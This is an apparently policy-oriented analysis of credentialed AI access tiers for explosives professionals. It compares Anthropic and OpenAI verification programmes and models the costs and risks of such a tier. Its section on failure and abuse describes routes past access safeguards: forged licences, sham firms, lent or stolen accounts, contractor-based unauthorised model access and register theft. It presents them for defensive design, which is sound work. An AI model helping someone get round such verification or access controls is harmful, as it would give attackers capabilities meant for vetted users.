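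| Companies that make their own fireworks | Federal manufacturer's licence, plus confirmation of the person's role | The firm may manufacture, but not that every employee is an expert | Operating questions, and perhaps some formulation questions after a separate review |
| Humanitarian deminers | Competence certificate, confirmed by the employer or national authority | The person has trained to a stated level | Operating questions about disposal at that level |
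| Police and military disposal teams | Confirmation from the agency | The person has an official disposal role | Operating questions about disposal |
| British explosives users | Police certificate, plus the employer's confirmation for commercial work | The police consider the person fit and accept the reason given | Operating questions that match the certificate's purpose |
| Chemistry teachers | Teaching certificate or the school's confirmation | The person may teach or works at the school | None beyond safety questions; the school should supply approved procedures |
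| Students and trainees | Enrolment or a training contract | The person is learning under someone else's authority | None alone; operating answers through a verified supervisor |

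## Access tiers AI companies run, and what one for explosives work would need

Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for people who pass a check, but only in cybersecurity and the life sciences. An explosives tier could copy much of what they do, but it would have to change a few rules that suit large organisations and would shut out a self-employed blaster.

### Anthropic's programme for security work

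Security professionals have a problem that blasters would recognise. They test a company's defences by attacking them with the owner's permission, so their questions can look like a criminal's. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers them three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | None by default, but an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
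| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, and building the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants need a paid plan and must prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital driving licences or employee badges. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, such as during an appeal.

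Applicants for Defense Access need to do little more than describe their work, accept the terms and, if they are organisations, confirm two security measures. Staff must log in with more than a password, and at least every seven days the organisation must replace the keys that let its software use Claude. Anthropic will tighten both rules on 15 December 2026.

For Red Team Access, an organisation must also use company accounts and devices that it controls, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. A security testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. A one-person firm would not meet the requirement for two testers.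 For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

Applicants do best with evidence that Anthropic can check for itself, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A blaster in a state that publishes its licence holders would therefore have an advantage over one in a state that doesn't.

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their conversations so it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default period for its Mythos models, the most capable in the programme. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work.

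Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including help with extortion, physical damage or anything the user says is malicious. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so if a mining company's security team had Red Team Access, the company's blasters would still get the usual refusals.

### Whether Anthropic's life sciences programme reaches chemistry

Anthropic's second, newer programme is the Life Sciences Verification Program. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, while professionals approved under the programme can use Mythos for research and development, with all safeguards outside the life sciences still on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants when it launched Mythos 5.1.

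The programme seems to cover chemistry only where it serves biology or medicine, but the blocks are broader. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in both biology and chemistry would have to keep using its less capable Opus models for the time being. The same announcement described the planned access programme as one for "life sciences professionals".

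A chemist developing a drug could therefore expect to qualify eventually, but one studying energetic materials might face the same block and have no programme to apply to. Even if the second chemist gained access through a medical project, the safeguards on explosives would still apply.

### OpenAI's routes

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI launched the first for American companies in April 2026 and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users.

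OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. OpenAI has checked Discovery users less than Research users and monitors them more closely.

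Only organisations can apply. An authorised representative fills in the application, and an owner or administrator then accepts the terms. OpenAI forbids approved users from sharing their login details or giving outsiders access through their own products.

Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan. The head of the laboratory applies, and approval covers only that laboratory. A laboratory in Britain has no such plan, so it would have to apply through a business agreement between its university and OpenAI.

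A different programme relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have misconduct policies, regular reviews of who has access and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party wins damages, it must cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI may approve supervised science education, among other uses.

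OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements. The company admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Approved institutions get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons.

OpenAI runs a cybersecurity programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who is enrolled in OpenAI's programme, describes Anthropic's as similar. If Liu joined as an individual, which seems likely, OpenAI is more welcoming to people who work alone in cybersecurity than to those who work alone in biology.

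### The gap for explosives work

Neither company appears to have a programme for explosives. Anthropic mentions none in its usage policy, and the OpenAI programmes described above cover only cybersecurity and the life sciences. Another developer could have an undisclosed arrangement with a mining company.

Government contracts might help some military disposal teams. Anthropic can offer governments special terms that depend on the customer's public mission and legal powers. Destroying unexploded shells is a public mission, so an army's disposal unit would have a good case, though it is unclear whether any unit has such a contract. New terms would change only the written rules, and the model might still refuse because of its training.

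A contract with an army wouldn't automatically cover the commercial firms that clear its old firing ranges. Humanitarian charities such as HALO Trust aren't government customers. An army can also buy a model built for soldiers, like those EdgeRunner AI develops, but a small demining organisation probably can't.

### Whether approval reduces false refusals

There appears to be no published comparison of refusal rates for approved and ordinary users. Because the companies deliberately loosen their safeguards for approved users, it is reasonable to assume that these users get fewer refusals, which is the main benefit of the tiers, but how many fewer is unknown.

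Two figures Anthropic has published aren't evidence on this point, because they describe the general public, whose credentials Anthropic hadn't checked. One is the 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks. The other is that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of the company's coding tool about 60% less often per session than before. Part of the cybersecurity improvement also came from a policy change that let everyone use Fable to look for software flaws.

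Anthropic warns approved security users that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. Some of these occur because, on most products, an administrator has to assign access to the right people after approval. Others presumably come from the model's training, so a looser classifier wouldn't prevent them.

That second cause could matter a lot for explosives. If most of a blaster's refusals come from the model, a company could approve the blaster and relax the classifier, and the blaster would still get almost as many refusals. The company would have to train the model to respond to a verified status that only the company could set, much as *Mark, Don't Erase* trained a model to answer dangerous biology questions only when a marker was present. It could easily check the result by putting the same 200 questions to an approved account and an ordinary one.

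### A sketch of an explosives tier

An explosives programme could leave safety questions open to everyone and have two levels that require an application:

| Level | What it opens | Who may join | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Safety questions, and the parts of operating questions that don't concern the charges | Anyone | None |
| Operator | Operating questions within the person's licensed field, including the arrangement of commercial charges | Firms, agencies, charities and self-employed people | Photo ID, a personal licence or training record, and a current permit or an employer's confirmation |
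| Manufacturer | Some formulation questions about products the firm may lawfully make | Firms only, with up to 25 named staff | The same, plus a manufacturer's licence and an interview with an explosives specialist |

At the operator level, a quarry blaster's account wouldn't give access to answers about demolishing a chimney, and a deminer's access would match the level on their competence certificate. The limit of 25 people is copied from Anthropic's most restricted tier. Universities that study energetic materials could apply at the manufacturer level by proving they have a permit or exemption instead of the licence.

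The model would still refuse some requests from everyone, whatever they could prove. It would refuse to help with improvised devices, with making explosives outside a licensed site or with getting explosives past security, and it would refuse any request from someone who has expressed a wish to hurt people. No lawful job in the five occupations depends on getting answers to these requests. Disposal teams need to deal with improvised devices, but they should get that training from their own agency.

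Anthropic requires in-house security teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test beforehand. An explosives tier could use a similar rule. The model would help a blaster check or revise a plan, and a qualified person would still sign it before anyone loaded a hole.

The company could keep conversations at the two upper levels for 30 days. Its records should show which account asked, under which licence, and whether the model answered or declined or a classifier intervened. The company could then publish the missing refusal rate for approved users. Its software should delete the addresses of explosives stores before saving anything. Reviewers would need to know the trade, since someone unfamiliar with blast plans might flag all of them.

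Applicants should be able to appeal against a rejection. Anthropic lets rejected security applicants apply again after seven days, which helps someone who sent the wrong document but wouldn't help a blaster whose state keeps no public register, because the second application would fail like the first. A company running an explosives tier should tell applicants which piece of evidence failed and offer them another way to prove the same thing. Anyone whose licence had lapsed or been suspended would have to take that up with the issuing authority.

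Approved users need a separate way to challenge a refusal. They could press a button to send the exchange to a specialist, who would release the answer or explain the refusal within a working day. A crew standing beside loaded holes can't wait that long, so the refusal message should include instructions to ring the supplier or the blaster in charge.

### Three applicants

A limestone quarry with 20 employees, three of them blasters, would be easy to approve on paper. The safety manager would apply with the business registration number and a photo ID. The firm's federal permit would appear in ATF's online search. The blasters would send their state licences, and their letters of clearance would serve as background checks.

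The quarry is more likely to have trouble meeting computer security requirements. If the blasters use their own phones and share one email address, they can't meet Anthropic's rules for red teams. The lighter rules that now apply to Defense Access would be more realistic at the operator level, although the three blasters would still need separate accounts.

Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside security testers to have the testing firm apply for access. Under the same rule, if the quarry hired a contractor to do its blasting, the contractor would get operator access and the quarry manager would stay at the open level. The manager then couldn't use the model to question the contractor's plan, even though a client's questions are a useful safeguard. A better rule would let the contractor nominate one person at each client's site for access.

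A self-employed fireworks operator couldn't apply under OpenAI's terms for biology, because only organisations can. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules would allow this operator only the lowest tier. The sketched operator level accepts self-employed people, so the photo ID and a state operator's licence would meet most of its requirements.

The last requirement is harder to meet. The display companies that hire the operator, perhaps four in a summer, hold the federal permits, and it's possible that none will feel responsible for a freelancer's software. Confirmation from any one of them should be enough. Where the state doesn't license operators, the applicant would also need a training record, which someone who learned on the job might not have. An operator who applies on Friday for help with a Saturday show could also get access too late, even if the AI company meets a two-day target.

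The secondary-school teacher wants to know how to prepare a mixture for a demonstration. A teaching certificate doesn't give access to answers about formulation, so the application fails at the first step. The teacher can still ask about hazards, safety screens and distances without applying, and can get the procedure from the school.

A company could copy OpenAI's allowance for supervised science education and let schools apply as institutions. But few schools could name an insider-threat lead, and a careful head teacher might refuse to take on an AI company's legal costs. Using a printed procedure from a science advisory service would be much easier.

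### What applicants would gain and lose

For many operators, applying might take more time than the tier would save. In the earlier worked example, each worker gets 15 false refusals a year. If better training and safeguards removed most of them, about three would be left, on operating questions. If the tier fixed all three, it would save the worker $22.50 a year, at $7.50 each. If applying took two hours at $30 an hour, the worker would need two years and eight months to recover the $60. By then a three-year federal permit would be almost due for renewal, and the AI company would probably want new documents.

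The result depends heavily on how much time is lost. If each refusal took up an hour instead of 15 minutes, the worker would save $90 a year and recover the cost in eight months. Sole operators would therefore have the most reason to apply, but they are also the most likely to lack a document.

The AI company would find it even harder to justify the expense. If 1,200 of the example's 6,000 workers joined, the tier would save them a total of $27,000 a year. Reviewing their applications would cost $60,000, assuming each took one hour of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. The company would also have to pay for retraining a model, learning each state's licensing rules and reading flagged conversations.

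A company that already runs such programmes would spend less on an explosives tier. Anthropic has applicants choose a programme from a list in a single online portal, so a new tier could reuse the portal and identity checks. A company might also accept a loss if it thought refusals were contributing to accidents, or if a large customer wanted the tier. The life sciences have many large customers, and OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind with Amgen and Moderna among its users. In blasting, the nearest equivalents are the big mining companies and explosives suppliers, and a tier built for them would probably have entry rules that suited them.

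Members would also give up some privacy, since they would have to hand over a photo ID and perhaps a selfie, and let the company store their questions. Anthropic promises not to train its models on identity data and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners and in response to valid legal demands. For blasters, the conversations may be more sensitive than the ID. A thief who obtained both could connect a named person with a quarry, a delivery date and a store of explosives.

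Large organisations will have a way to reduce this exposure. Anthropic is introducing a system for enterprise customers in which the customer keeps the conversations on cloud storage it controls and, by default, does any human review itself. A one-person contractor has no such storage and nobody to do the review. The largest mining companies could get both answers and privacy, while a sole operator would have to choose between them.

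An explosives supplier could spare small firms much of this by passing the checks once and running a chatbot for its customers, but the rules on sharing access would currently prevent this. Anthropic can approve a security firm that uses Claude to do work for clients, or a product in which clients can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients type their own questions. OpenAI doesn't allow any customer-facing products for GPT-Rosalind.

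Those rules make sense in cybersecurity, where a firm might know little about its clients. An explosives supplier knows much more, because it must confirm that customers can legally receive explosives before delivering any. An AI company could let suppliers offer operator access to those customers, provided each user had a separate account and lost it when the permit expired.

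## How a credentialed tier could fail or be abused

An access tier increases a system's attack surface, which is the set of all points at which someone could try to misuse the system or break into it. Besides rewording their questions, which is all they can do without a tier, attackers can submit a false application, use a member's account or steal the list of members. Every new login, document check and database adds to the attack surface.

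Most of the evidence on how an explosives tier might fail comes from other systems that control access to something dangerous. The most useful comparisons are licences for radioactive material, sales of synthetic DNA and an AI model that Anthropic released only to selected partners.

### False credentials and sham firms

GAO, the federal watchdog that tested chatbots in 2026, has also covertly tested the controls on radioactive material three times to see whether someone with no lawful use for the material could obtain it.

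In 2007, GAO investigators obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and then reached agreements to buy a dangerous quantity of radioactive material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). They also applied to a state regulator, but GAO withdrew that application when the state's examiners said they would visit first. The NRC suspended licensing on 1 June, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), and on 12 June it issued guidance that generally required a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before it granted a new licence.

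GAO later tested the improved process with three applications. Regulators refused two after visiting. In the third case, an official accepted GAO's assurances without looking closely, and GAO got its licence. The NRC responded with more training, and since 2019 its guidance has required an in-person visit to every applicant that regulators don't already know. Three applications are too few to show how well the process worked, since the 95% interval for two refusals out of three runs from 21% to 94%.

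In the most recent test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), two sellers accepted a forged licence and sold GAO radioactive material, which it sent back. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, a third order failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent. GAO asked the NRC to make sellers confirm such licences with the regulator. The NRC's commissioners split 2–2 on a rule that would have required this, and the recommendation was still open in March 2026. The NRC expects to finish work in early 2027 on documents that are harder to forge.

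An AI company's main control against forged credentials is to confirm each one with its issuer. ATF's online search makes this easy for federal explosives permits. When confirming with an employer, the company should use contact details from a public register, not the ones on the application. Neither step helps with credentials that no outsider can look up, such as many deminers' certificates.

A sham firm is harder to detect because its permit may be genuine. An AI company that requires a federal permit benefits from ATF's interviews and background checks. But the 2016 test shows that a visit can miss a sham firm if the visitor doesn't ask the right questions.

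ATF carried out 920 inspections of explosives applications in the 2025 fiscal year. It approved 723 and denied only 2, while applicants abandoned or withdrew the other 195. Inspections may stop some applicants without a formal denial, since GAO's 2007 application to the state regulator would also have counted as a withdrawal. Some of the 195 were presumably honest firms that gave up on the paperwork.

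### What DNA sellers ask their customers

Companies that sell synthetic DNA are in a similar position to an AI company with an explosives tier. American law doesn't generally require them to screen customers, and a customer who dislikes their questions can go to a competitor.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested whether voluntary checks would stop an unauthorised customer. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they ordered from 38 suppliers legal fragments of the DNA of tightly controlled agents. Thirty-six shipped, and only one of those asked for proof that a third party had authorised the work.

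*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, called the study misleading because suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The consortium argued that its members had screened correctly. If suppliers did know of the connection, the test partly measured how much they trust a famous university. This objection is weaker for eight American firms outside the consortium. Edison and colleagues tested them again after police were supposed to have spoken to them, and all eight shipped the fragments without verifying the customer's identity.

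A test without deception gave a better result. The US standards agency NIST placed 12 orders with various suppliers for DNA from dangerous viruses, which it needed for its own reference materials. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that nine orders led to some follow-up with the customer and three went through without any. Those three may not be failures, since a supplier might have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Many suppliers asked questions, but NIST's orders didn't test whether they would notice a dishonest answer.

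Several DNA suppliers told Edison and colleagues that they couldn't demand authorisation for legal orders without losing business. An AI company could face the same pressure if a competitor offered blasters a tier with fewer checks. A legal requirement can help. After publicity in 2024 about French rules on DNA fragments, screening increased among suppliers that served French researchers, including some that had earlier turned down free screening software. AI companies have no such legal duty, so they could compete by requiring fewer checks.

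Someone outside the company should also test the checks. The US government planned to develop stress tests for DNA screening, but, according to Epstein and colleagues, President Trump rescinded the order behind the plan before the responsible department had produced any. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out an independent plan to place orders through customers with different attributes. Outside testers could use the same design for an explosives tier, submitting lawful and false applications and publishing how many of each the company accepted.

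### Lent, sold and stolen accounts

Carefully vetting applicants doesn't help if someone else then uses the account. A foreman might innocently share a login with the crew. Other members might sell access or have their accounts stolen.

Access to a restricted model can quickly spread beyond its approved users. Anthropic meant Claude Mythos Preview for a few partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group of unapproved people had used the model since its release in April, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, EM360Tech reports.

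This group came in through a contractor's system, so stricter vetting of those partners would not have kept it out. An explosives tier would therefore need to apply the same access rules to contractors, reviewers and support staff as to its members.

SecureDNA, a free screening system for DNA orders, has a good model for controlling individual access. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes how a researcher can get permission to order specific controlled sequences. Only that researcher can use the permission, with a physical security key, and a biosafety officer must approve it with a second key. Under a similar system at a quarry, the blaster would hold one key and the safety manager the other. Access would cover only quarry blasting, so a stolen account would be less useful.

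Members should also have to report a lost key or a suspicious login promptly. Explosives users must already report any theft or loss from their stock within 24 hours of discovering it, according to ATF's *U.S. Bomb Data Center*.

Security keys stop someone who has only a stolen password, but they can't stop a member from sharing both the password and the key, or from copying an answer into an email. The company could warn members that it will suspend anyone who passes on restricted answers, but it would seldom find out when someone had.

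### A licensed person who turns malicious

A blaster with a genuine licence may become dangerous years after passing a background check, but nobody appears to publish a count of attacks by licensed explosives users. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)* lists 254 bombings in the United States and its territories in 2025, but doesn't record how many involved someone with a licence. Of the 1,076 main charges that agencies reported for explosions of all kinds between 2021 and 2025, only 11 were dynamite, detonating cord or similar blasting products, while 362 were fireworks or other pyrotechnics and 415 were unknown or not recorded. These figures are only a rough guide, because so many charges are unidentified and because they include accidents as well as attacks, but they suggest that commercial blasting products are seldom used in bombs.

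Reported thefts from licence holders are rare too. There were six in 2025, or about one for every 1,500 federal licences and permits, and thieves took pyrotechnics most often. Licence holders also reported 114 losses, usually because of poor records or because the explosives couldn't be recovered after a misfire. Some thefts could be hidden among these losses, since an employee who stole a small amount might make it look like a counting error. The figures count incidents, not the quantity missing, and leave out military explosives.

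The usual safeguard is to keep checking people and businesses after approving them. ATF carried out 3,304 compliance inspections of explosives businesses in the 2025 fiscal year, and only six led to a recommendation to revoke a licence. An AI company could check every few months that a member's permit is valid and that the member still works for the same employer. It could also watch for changes in what a member asks, such as a quarry blaster starting to ask about crowded buildings.

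These checks would miss a member with a clean record who asks ordinary questions. But an experienced blaster already has training, colleagues to ask and possibly access to explosives, so answers about arranging charges would add little to what they could do. An impostor with no experience would gain more from them. For operating questions, the company should therefore put more effort into keeping impostors out than into predicting which genuine blasters might turn violent.

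### Theft of the register

A register of approved users would show who works with explosives, for whom and under what licence. This would help thieves looking for explosives and anyone who wanted to pose as a real blaster.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

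A leaked name and email address is a nuisance for most customers, but a leak from a list of approved explosives users would also reveal each person's occupation and might help a thief choose which quarry to watch. The intrusion didn't involve such a list, but it shows that the ordinary business systems where a company might easily keep one can be less secure than the AI model itself.

The best protection against theft is to store less data. Once a company has checked a licence, it needs to keep only the result, the level of access and the expiry date. It could delete the scan, keep no record of where explosives are stored, and hold members' names separately from their conversations. An outside identity-checking firm would need to follow the same rules, because otherwise its records would be a second register that could be stolen.

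Some information would still be at risk, because the company needs to be able to contact its members and trace misuse to a person. A leaked member list would reveal little in states that already publish the names of licensed blasters. It would do more harm in Great Britain, where police don't appear to publish such a list. A leak anywhere would do the most harm if it also included members' conversations.

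### Gradual widening of who qualifies

A tier may start with licensed blasters and then admit their trainees, their consultants and hobbyists with a police certificate. Each addition can be reasonable, but a company may admit people because they complain or pay, without asking whether the original checks suit the new groups.

The average across a tier can hide a higher share of attackers in one group. Suppose a tier has 9,500 lawful members and one attacker, then admits a new group of 500 lawful members and five attackers. The whole tier now has about 1,670 lawful members per attacker, but the new group has only 100. Under the earlier assumptions, answering operating questions is worthwhile only above 67 lawful members per attacker, so the new group is much closer to the limit than the tier as a whole.

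A company can guard against this by assessing each new group separately, publishing the entry rules and making access expire unless the member renews it. An outside auditor could review a sample of the exceptions staff granted. But the company could still change its own rules, and an auditor who objected could not reverse the decision unless a law or contract allowed it.

### The two errors of verification

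Every check turns away some lawful applicants and admits some malicious ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 lawful people and 10 malicious ones apply to a tier, and that the check wrongly rejects 5% of the lawful applicants and catches 90% of the malicious ones.

| | Lawful applicants | Malicious applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10,000 | 10 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 1 |
| Rejected | 500 | 9 |

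The check rejects 500 professionals and admits one attacker. It raises the number of lawful users per malicious user from 1,000 among applicants to 9,500 among members. But 98% of the people it rejects are honest, so a company shouldn't treat a failed application as grounds for closing an account or calling the police.

If each attempt were independent, letting people apply a second time would cut the number of rejected professionals from 500 to 25, while the expected number of attackers admitted would rise from 1 to 1.9. In practice, someone who lacks a document will usually fail twice for the same reason. The second check should therefore accept a different kind of evidence, which would also make it harder for an attacker to succeed by repeating a false claim.

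The company could also make the first check stricter. Suppose the new check catches 99% of malicious applicants but rejects 15% of lawful ones. It would turn away another 1,000 professionals, who would each lose the estimated $22.50 a year that the tier saves its members, or $22,500 a year in total. The tier would admit 0.9 fewer attackers on average. The stricter check is worthwhile only if keeping out one attacker averts more than $25,000 of expected harm a year.

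Under the earlier assumptions, the expected harm from answering an attacker is $500 for an operating question and $50,000 for a formulation question. Ten operating answers would cause only $5,000 of expected harm if each added as much as the first. The lighter check is therefore better for a tier that allows operating questions, and the stricter check is better for one that allows formulation questions.

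A few studies have measured how accurate such checks are. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarises a study by Acelas and colleagues, who used 41 customer profiles to test how well people and AI models could verify buyers of sensitive DNA. Human screeners passed about 80% of the verification tasks, and the best AI model passed 90%. These results don't separate honest customers turned away from dishonest ones accepted, so they can't replace the assumed rates of 5% and 90%.

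AI assistance also cut the average cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with a person still reviewing the AI's findings. At those prices, checking the 10,010 applicants in the example would cost about $141,000 by hand or $12,000 with AI. An explosives check would probably cost more, because someone might have to call an employer or a state licensing office.

In the DNA study, screeners missed more warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. Many self-employed blasters and fireworks operators probably do the same. A company that relied on work email addresses would either reject too many self-employed workers or learn too little about them, so it should measure both errors separately for this group.

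### How much risk the tier adds

An attacker who gets into the tier doesn't necessarily become more dangerous. Added risk is what the tier gives attackers beyond what they could get from public sources and other AI models:

added risk = *M* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) × *H*

*M* is the number of attackers who get into the tier, *c*₁ is the chance that each carries out an attack with the tier's help, and *c*₀ is the chance without it. *H* is again the harm from an attack, and *c*₁ − *c*₀ is the *u* in the expected harm standard.

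There is a good argument that a credentialed tier would add little risk today, because attackers can already turn to handbooks, open-weight models and other chatbots. Users of the tier would have to show identification and have every question recorded. An attacker with easier and more anonymous options would have little reason to apply, and one who did might be easier to catch.

The counterargument is that those options may not last. AI companies are improving their safeguards, and if most chatbots reliably refused attackers, attackers would have more reason to try to enter a tier that still answered. DNA screening offers a parallel. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen their orders before the risk falls meaningfully. A supplier that doesn't screen matters much more once nearly all the others do.

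The two arguments are compatible, because they describe different times. The next table assumes that one attacker gets in, that an attack costs $50 million and that closing the other routes makes the tier's help ten times as valuable:

| Class of question | Added chance of an attack, other routes open | Added risk, other routes open | Added risk, other routes mostly closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | $0 | $0 |
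| Operating | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Formulation | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

A credentialed tier adds nothing for safety questions because everyone should already get those answers. For operating questions, it would save 9,500 members $22.50 each a year, or $213,750 in total, and the risk is small by comparison. Even with the other routes mostly closed, the risk would outweigh that saving only if there were more than 40 attackers.

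For formulation questions, though, a single attacker would add $500,000 of risk if the other routes were mostly closed, more than twice the saving. Far fewer people would also have a lawful reason to join. ATF counts 2,006 licensed manufacturers of explosives, and if each had one member who saved $22.50 a year, the total would be about $45,000. That is less than the $50,000 of risk a single attacker would add even with the other routes open. To be worth the risk, a formulation tier would have to save its members much more than this or admit far fewer attackers.

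Because of open-weight models, the other routes are unlikely to close completely, but the gap between those models and the tier could widen or narrow. Explosives specialists with suitable clearance could measure this gap once a year by comparing the tier's answers with what a search engine and the best open-weight models provide. If the tier's answers to a class of question had become much more useful to an attacker, the company could tighten the entry check for that class only.
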